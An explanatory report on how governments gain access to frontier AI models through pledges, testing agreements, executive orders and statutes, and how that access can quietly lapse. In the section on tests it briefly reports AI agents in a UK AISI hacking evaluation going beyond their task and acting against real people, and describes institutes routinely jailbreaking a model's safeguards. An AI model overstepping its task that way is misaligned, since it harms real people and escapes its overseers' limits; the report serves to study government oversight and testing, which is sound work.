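# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments as a Basis for Government Access to Frontier Models

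## What government access to frontier models is and what it can rest on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Government access to frontier models is whatever a public authority can learn about them from the companies that build them. Companies may give officials documents, answer their questions, let them use the model, or let them use a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Tests that officials run themselves before a model's public release are called pre-deployment testing. In the United States and the United Kingdom, this kind of access depends mostly on the developers' consent.

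A government that waits for a model's general release gets access on the same day as everyone else, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. This timing matters in computer security, for example. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By June, Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws. If defenders get such a model first, they can patch the software of hospitals and power grids before attackers know where to look. If everyone gets it at once, attackers can start looking for flaws while defenders are still writing and installing patches.

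Developers test their own models and also hire outside firms to test them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argued in a speech that these outside firms lack the capacity and security clearances to stand in for a government (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Mythos and similar models changed minds in Washington. The Trump administration had put speed ahead of scrutiny, although some testing continued throughout. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, published by Axios, called this a sharp change. Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their models that are most capable of hacking.

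### The two institutes

Each country has one main body for this work. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used here throughout. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a 29 September order in which Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

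The center's duties barely changed with its latest renaming. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the one Lutnick gave in 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot compel anyone, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to its staff.

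The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers. Transformer estimates its funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times, and gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

### The five parts of access

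Government access to frontier models can mean very different things. Arrangements can differ in who gets access, what they can access, when they get it, how deep the access goes, and what anyone may do with the findings.

Access depends partly on which agency and which country are involved. The May 2026 agreements give access to CAISI, a civilian body, although NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that evaluators from across government may take part. Under Executive Order 14409, the central figure is the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that this one official both sets the threshold for a model and decides whether the model meets it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments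 in 2024 spoke of sharing details with their "home governments", which the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines by the location of a company's headquarters. Britain is therefore not a home government to OpenAI or Anthropic, and could receive details from them only as some other "trusted actor".

"To what" covers both the kind of material and the choice of models. A developer may share a safety report without giving access to the model. An arrangement may also cover only some models. Executive Order 14409, for example, applies to a "covered frontier model", which officials identify by a classified measure of hacking ability. A model with alarming biological capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would not be covered by the order, though it would still be within CAISI's remit.

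Under the order, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before the public. The order's wording sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access for only a few hours would still comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a review too short to identify the risks among the gaps that the voluntary design could leave.

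Depth is what testers can do with the model once they have it. With the safeguards on, a tester mostly learns how well the model refuses. To learn what the model can do, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, which NIST says developers frequently supply to CAISI. In tests reported on 1 December 2026, UK AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, without its usual safeguards, attack a simulated company network that had no human defenders. The public version might have refused the task. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the model's attack took just over five hours.

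Officials might pass their findings to the developer, circulate them among agencies, publish them, or use them to hold up a release. The May 2026 agreements provide for information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may still release the model after seeing a worrying result.

Any one of the five can shrink while the others stay the same. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (a Wall Street Journal article) reported that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on models, while the testing itself continued. NIST still published some material, including a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance. But the government could see as much of American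 models as before while the public saw less.

### Four footings and how each one ends

Access has to rest on something, and there are four candidates. They differ most in how they end.

| Footing | Who can end it | By what act | Public record of the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Any signatory, for itself | Ceasing to do what it promised | None required |
| Testing agreement | Either party | A letter, or no test of the next model | None, unless a party announces it |
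| Executive order | The president | A further order | Yes, for the order; not for a developer's withdrawal from a voluntary scheme under it |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court | A vote, or a judgment | Yes |

A pledge is a public promise by companies, made to or with a government, that has no penalty of its own. Seven companies made the first one at the White House in July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When eight more joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledge as a "bridge to government action". In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep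 the pledge until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That ending would be public, but a company that simply stopped keeping the pledge would not have to notify anyone. The Seoul signatories did undertake to explain changes of approach in public updates, but that undertaking is also voluntary and just as easy to drop.

The newest pledge, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, may not provide any basis for government access. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes steps that assign the checking to external auditors and committees of each company's board.

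A testing agreement is a negotiated document between one developer and one government body, often called a "memorandum of understanding" (MOU). CAISI's predecessor announced the first American ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding, so either side can withdraw. Outsiders know only what the parties choose to tell them. In May 2026 they learned that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements from a sentence in a press release and a spokesperson's remark to Axios that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". The stated reason was to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, which does not reveal the terms. Later that month, Transformer found, the Commerce Department removed the section on the newer agreements from its website without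 explanation, though the agreements themselves had not ended.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It is printed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a president can revoke it by signing another, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI safety (number 14110 of 30 October 2023). The order may be the only part of an arrangement that the public can see. In Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers and ruled out reading that section as authority for compulsory licensing. The White House finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not released it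 by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials could rewrite an unpublished framework, or a developer could leave it, without any change appearing in the Federal Register.

A statute can give the government a right of access, meaning a power to demand information or a model, with a penalty for refusal. A developer cannot end this right by changing its mind. The American AI Security Act, a bill in committee that Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would create such a right. Developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models before release for 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Even a legal right would be worth little to an agency without the staff to use it, and under the bill a developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

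One of these bases for access can end while others continue, so a repeal alone doesn't show that access has ended. Axios traces the AI Safety Institute's founding to Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in May 2026.

### Lapse and quiet lapse

It is also a mistake to assume that access continues because the documents are still in place. A lapse is the end or serious reduction of access in practice, whatever terms remain in the documents. A lapse is quiet if no vote, repeal or official notice makes it public, even if reporters later uncover it.

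Repeal is different because it ends a document, and access may continue under another. A breach is a failure to do what a document promises. Breach and lapse often occur separately. Under the Seoul text, companies share non-public details with governments "as appropriate", so a company could share almost nothing without clearly breaking its word. That would be a lapse without a breach. A breach can also occur without a lapse. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give UK AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to. If that is right, they had not kept their promise, but access had not lapsed because it had never begun.

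In a renegotiation, the parties agree to new terms, which may be wider or narrower than the old ones. This counts as a lapse only if the new terms let the government learn much less. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether that has happened when the agreements are unpublished, as with the American renegotiations of 2026.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports from September 2026 that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It would be Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. If the reports were accurate, the institute had less access to those models even though nobody had repealed its standing arrangements. A quiet lapse would look like this at the start. Access did not end completely, since by December the institute was publishing results on two OpenAI models. But testing a model is not the same as testing it before launch,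 so those results cannot settle what happened in September.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the first White House pledge.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** Four developers agree at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing.
- **21 May 2024:** The British and South Korean governments announce the Seoul commitments, with sixteen signatories.
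- **29 August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **3 June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and technology executives sign the White House accord.
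- **10 November 2026:** Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- **1 December 2026:** UK AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved its hardest cyberattack test.

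## What the White House and Seoul pledges promise governments

Many of the promises in the main pledges, such as watermarking AI-generated images and researching bias, have nothing to do with government access. The companies' promises to governments take up only a few sentences, and most leave each company to decide when and how far to keep them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. The first seven signed in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. Apple signed on 26 July 2024, and the White House welcomed its signature in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI is not among the signatories.

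In the second of the eight commitments, the one about governments, the companies undertook to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The only definite step they agreed to was establishing or joining a forum for developing shared standards, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. The companies also say they will "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". A company could satisfy most of this commitment by joining an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, to which six of the signatories belong.

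In the White House fact sheet of 21 July 2023, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials wrote that the companies "commit to sharing information" with governments. This summary omits the pledge's qualifier, "work toward", so anyone who read only the fact sheet would think the companies had promised more than they had.

The first commitment, on testing, is firmer but gives officials no role. Companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They agreed to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and whether a model can copy itself, and to draw on "independent domain experts". Each company picks its own experts, none of whom has to work for a government. The commitment applies to major public releases, so it doesn't cover a model that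 a company uses only in-house.

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, has a related gap. Companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations, but they may leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a bioweapon could itself be a hazard, but the 2023 text does not require companies to send the omitted results to a government instead.

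Two different scope clauses narrow these promises further. The July signatories limited any commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among their examples of that frontier. They did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. The first reading covers nearly every large model released since then, while the second covers only a model that is more powerful than all its rivals when it is released.

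For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This covers more models from companies behind the frontier. Cohere's best new model would count even if it trailed OpenAI's by a year. However, both clauses include the word "overall", so a small model that is unusually good at hacking could fall outside either one. The scope clauses narrow the firm commitments but probably don't apply to the vague one on information sharing, which mentions no particular models.

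The September text also made both red-teaming and information sharing subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Contractual obligations matter most here because a company writes its own contracts. If it has promised a customer or partner confidentiality, it can cite that promise as a reason not to share information.

The clause that keeps the pledge in effect until regulation replaces it is also vague. The companies did not specify whose regulations count, or who decides when these cover "substantially the same issues". California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* One signatory could argue that laws like this have already ended parts of its pledge, while another could argue that only a federal law would. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI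 Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges remained in place after Biden's executive order was revoked, but this does not settle which regulations would end them.

The same researchers found the commitments vague when they tried to score the signatories. The commitments didn't specify how to test whether a company had kept them, so the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, one of them about sharing information with government. The companies scored 53% on average, based on public evidence. The researchers also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. A government would have had to decide what the companies had promised before it could check whether they were doing it.

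### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The sixteen original Seoul signatories were more international. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

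The Seoul signatories promised three outcomes. They would identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models; they would be accountable for doing so, with clear roles and enough resources; and their approaches would be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". To show how it was achieving these outcomes, each was to publish a safety framework describing how it handles severe risks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. Some missed the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American research group METR, later showed seven signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Nvidia.

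The scope is wider than in 2023. A model counts as frontier AI if it can "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the second-best developer no longer gets off so easily. Home governments come up in three places where they might contribute or learn something:

- **Paragraph I, on assessing risks.** Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and evaluations by home governments are among the examples.
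- **Paragraph II, on thresholds.** Each company sets the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph VII, on transparency.** Companies may keep some details from the public, but they "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

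Paragraph VII fills a gap in the 2023 pledge by saying that a company should still share results with someone when they are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. This is the closest any of the three pledges comes to promising access, but it covers information about how the company is carrying out its commitments and does not require the company to let anyone use the model.

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text, three of them in the passages above. The signatories named no one to judge what is appropriate, so each company judges for itself. It can decide that a two-page summary is enough, or a briefing after launch. It can also share the details with a private evaluator instead of its home government, since home governments are only one kind of trusted actor. The company's duty is weaker still in paragraph I, because it only has to consider results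 that exist, and a company that never lets officials run an evaluation has no government results to consider.

There is a decent argument for leaving this promise loose. A strict duty to hand over safety details would also have applied to Zhipu.ai, whose home government is China's, and not every government in Seoul would have welcomed that. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and government agencies leak information. But a promise loose enough to cover every pairing of company and state guarantees very little in any one case. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) starts from paragraphs I and VII because that question was still open eight months after the summit.

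Britain gets less from this wording than its role as co-host would suggest. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there, so Britain is not the home government of any of them. UK AISI could still qualify as a trusted actor, or as one of the "other bodies" that a company's own government deems appropriate to evaluate its models, but either way someone else has to choose it. The UK government also strengthened the wording in its announcement, much as the White House had done, by writing that companies "will take input" on thresholds when they had agreed only that they "should".

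In paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks and in checking whether they keep to their frameworks. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer "not at all" and still comply fully. The paragraph doesn't give governments access, but it is useful to outsiders because it commits companies to saying publicly whether governments are involved. The preamble contains the commitment to explain changes of approach in public updates.

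### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is much shorter. Infosecurity Magazine counted two pages, one of them for signatures. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

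Most of the text appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Its core is "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
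2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

No layer of the accord gives a government anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, not to CAISI or any other agency. Officials have no say in choosing the auditor, and Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on best practices, but the accord reserves no seat for government at those meetings. Apart from Trump's signature, the accord mentions the state only in a remark that, in the future, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump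 seemed doubtful about outside inspection in general, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

Private evaluators may end up with more access than officials. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the accord adds little to what companies had already promised, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, which would have made the third layer a form of government access.

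The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) treats the government's absence as a strength, praising a design in which companies choose their own auditors and nobody needs a government licence. But it also criticises the accord for leaving the government's powers and duties undefined, including what officials may do to a company that falls short. The accord therefore gives officials no explicit right to see an audit and doesn't limit what they might demand from companies by other means.

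Trump's "morally binding" accord has no legal weight (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*) and contains no penalty. Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Whether a regulator could punish a company for breaking a public promise is a separate legal question. The accord's wording is also inconsistent, since companies "should" put the four layers in place but are "committed to doing this" in the closing lines.

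On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the milestones from the White House's statement. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance. Officials do learn something from a meeting like this, and more meetings may follow, but none of these milestones involves a report to the government.

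### The Paris declaration

Some of the same companies have since signed a pledge that, on paper, makes a stronger commitment to government oversight than the White House pledges or the Seoul text. Nine companies and nine governments signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain was among them, signing on 9 November, but the United States was not. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, "under the oversight of those authorities".

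In the part addressed specifically to them, developers agree to support evaluations by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is proportionate to the risk, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can cite that last phrase to justify continuing its current practice, whether it now gives UK AISI its models or gives it nothing.

The eight large American companies below have signed different combinations of these pledges.

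| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes (joined 2025) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A worked example: withholding a model

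A hypothetical American developer has signed both White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. It finishes a model more powerful than any on the market, and CAISI asks to test the model before launch. The developer refuses. Instead, outside specialists of its own choosing test the model, and an external auditor checks the company's controls. At launch the developer publishes a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model. Has it broken any of the three pledges?

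| Clause | What the developer owes | Has it broken the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, testing | Internal and external red-teaming with independent experts | No. The experts need not be officials. |
| 2023, information sharing | A place in a forum, and engagement with governments "as appropriate" | No. One refusal is compatible with both. |
| 2023, public reporting | A report on each significant release in scope | No. The system card serves. |
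| Seoul I, evaluations | Considering outside results "as appropriate" | No. CAISI has produced none. |
| Seoul II, thresholds | Home-government input "as appropriate" | No. This concerns the framework, and not access to a given model. |
| Seoul VII, unpublished details | Sharing them with trusted actors "as appropriate" | No, if some trusted actor receives them. Doubtful if none does. |
| Seoul VIII, outside involvement | Explaining whether governments take part | Only if the explanation is missing or out of date. |
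| Seoul preamble, changes of approach | A public update with reasons | Possibly, if the refusal is a new policy and the developer keeps it quiet. |
| 2026, four layers | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | No. None of them involves a government. |

The refusal therefore breaks no commitment, though hiding it might. If the developer's safety framework says that CAISI tests its major models before release, and the developer leaves that line in place after refusing a test, its explanation under paragraph VIII is no longer true. It can correct this by editing the line and publishing a reason. It can also call the refusal a one-off, in which case it has arguably not changed its approach and owes no update.

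The pledges help British testers even less. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly turned UK AISI away in September 2026. If they did, neither broke the Seoul text, because Britain is not their home government and they could choose other trusted actors. The White House accord came later that month and gives no government's testers a role. Both companies signed the Paris declaration alongside Britain in November, but the words "as appropriate" would still allow a similar refusal today.

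The developer might also keep the model in-house permanently. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting would then not apply, because they cover public releases. The Seoul text would still require the developer to assess the model's risks, and the accord would still require it to monitor the model during training. But none of the three pledges requires it to tell a government that the model exists.

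The testing agreements, which are also not legally binding, contain the promise that a company would break by refusing access. Under the first two agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give CAISI's predecessor their "major new models" before and after release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models*.

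## How a testing agreement works, step by step

Testing agreements give governments closer access to a model than pledges do, but CAISI has not published the text of its agreements. Outsiders have to piece the process together from press releases, test reports and executives' remarks. One of the fuller accounts, by CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) and UK AISI, describes how they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in autumn 2024. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are only of historical interest, but the procedure is still worth describing.

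A model goes through roughly seven steps. Neither the companies nor the governments have announced a penalty for skipping any of them.

| Step | Who decides | Written record | If someone skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Developer and agency | The agreement, usually unpublished | Officials can still ask for access, but have no agreed way of getting it |
| Notice of a coming model | Developer | None in public | Officials may first hear of the model at launch |
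| Delivery | Developer | Unknown | Officials can test only the public version |
| Tests | Agency, within the access it has | Transcripts, scores and a report | The access teaches the government little |
| Feedback | Agency | Findings sent to the developer | The developer launches without them |
| Release | Developer | Usually a system card | The model stays in-house |
| Public report | Agency, perhaps with the developer's consent | A summary or technical report | The public doesn't see the results |

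### Signing

On 29 August 2024, 54 days before the new Sonnet came out, CAISI announced its memorandum with Anthropic and a matching one with OpenAI. The agreements provide for access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI planned from the start to work closely with UK AISI on its feedback to both companies.

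Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* then counted all five major American labs as participants. That count leaves out Meta, which has signed three of the public pledges. In the May announcement, unlike the 2024 one, NIST said the agreements allow testing in classified environments and described them as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Flexible terms are useful when nobody knows what testing next year's models will need, but they make it harder to say what a company must do.

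UK AISI also signs testing agreements. Microsoft announced one in May 2026 that resembles its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. British testing is also voluntary, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the British government's role as more institutionalised than the US government's role under Executive Order 14409.

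### A memorandum or a research agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It does not require a specific statute, and if the parties have agreed that it is not legally binding, neither can sue the other for failing to follow it.

A firmer instrument under American law is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, a federal laboratory can sign a CRADA with a company and contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not money. The two sides agree in advance who may own or license any inventions. The statute also forbids officials to disclose trade secrets the company brings to the work, and it lets the agency withhold some results from public-records requests for up to five years.

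A CRADA would therefore protect a developer's secrets better than a memorandum alone, and it could make delivering a model a contractual duty. The developer might still be able to leave, since such agreements commonly let either side withdraw on written notice.

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are still memoranda after the renegotiation. The legal form of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is unclear because the May 2026 announcement uses only the word "agreements".

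Little else about the terms is public. CAISI gave no end date for the 2024 memoranda, and the partnerships were still running 20 months later. Either side can leave, but outsiders don't know whether it must give notice. The agreements presumably include confidentiality terms, since companies probably wouldn't hand over unreleased models without them. It is unclear whether these terms let a developer veto a public report, or how freely CAISI may share its findings with other agencies and the British. Outsiders also don't know who decides whether a new model is "major", how early a developer must mention it, or how many days of testing it must allow. If a company gave officials only one afternoon with a model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its word.

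### Notice and delivery

Advance notice matters because testers need time to prepare, and only the developer knows when a model is nearly finished. Testers had very little time to prepare for the new Sonnet. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the testing window only as "a limited period of access". If CAISI's access began with its agreement, it lasted at most the 54 days before release, and probably less.

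The version that a developer delivers for testing may differ from the one it releases. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 later in 2024, they received an early version without all the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many tests. Early delivery gives officials more time, but they spend some of it working around faults that the developer may fix before launch, and their results may understate what the finished model can do.

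Some testers get more than access to the model. In 2025 UK AISI received non-public testing resources and specially built configurations for its work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which relays OpenAI's account. These helped the testers find failures that would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce. OpenAI chose to provide them, and its agreement with UK AISI may not have required any of them.

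### The tests

For the new Sonnet, staff at both institutes began with a practice set of tasks. They checked the results by hand for faults in their own set-up that could make the model seem weaker than it was, fixed what they found and ran the full set. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so they made more fixes and ran everything again.

In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran whatever command it proposed in a sealed-off virtual computer, and returned the output so that it could choose its next command. This went on until the model finished or ran out of steps. The institutes compared the new Sonnet with three reference models: its own predecessor, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results:

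| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. The new Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models.

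The biology results depended heavily on how CAISI set up the tests. The model scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When CAISI also gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A team with less time might have skipped the tools and reported that the model was less capable.

Both institutes also attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used both public jailbreaks and its own, and could also routinely get past the safeguards.

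Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. The NSA was therefore helping to judge commercial models in 2024, 18 months before President Trump gave its director the central role. CAISI has since convened a standing group of experts from across government, the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members regularly give feedback on evaluations.

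By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement mentions pre-release tests, post-release assessments and "other research" together before giving this total, so 40 is not a count of models that officials saw before the public did. CAISI did not name the models or say how long any test lasted. One of the models was probably GPT-5.5, since Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI had confirmed giving it to the government before launch for national security testing.

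An agency may also be unable to run tests that a developer would allow. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agency paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its work only around the start of October. The agency's security changes included tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

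### Feedback, release and the public report

Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October 2024 even though both institutes had repeatedly got past its safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release, but they did not say how long before, or whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

Anthropic was not defying the testers, who warned in their technical report against treating the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a few abilities over a short time, and other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The warning also makes clear that Anthropic was in charge of the launch and decided what to do with the institutes' evidence.

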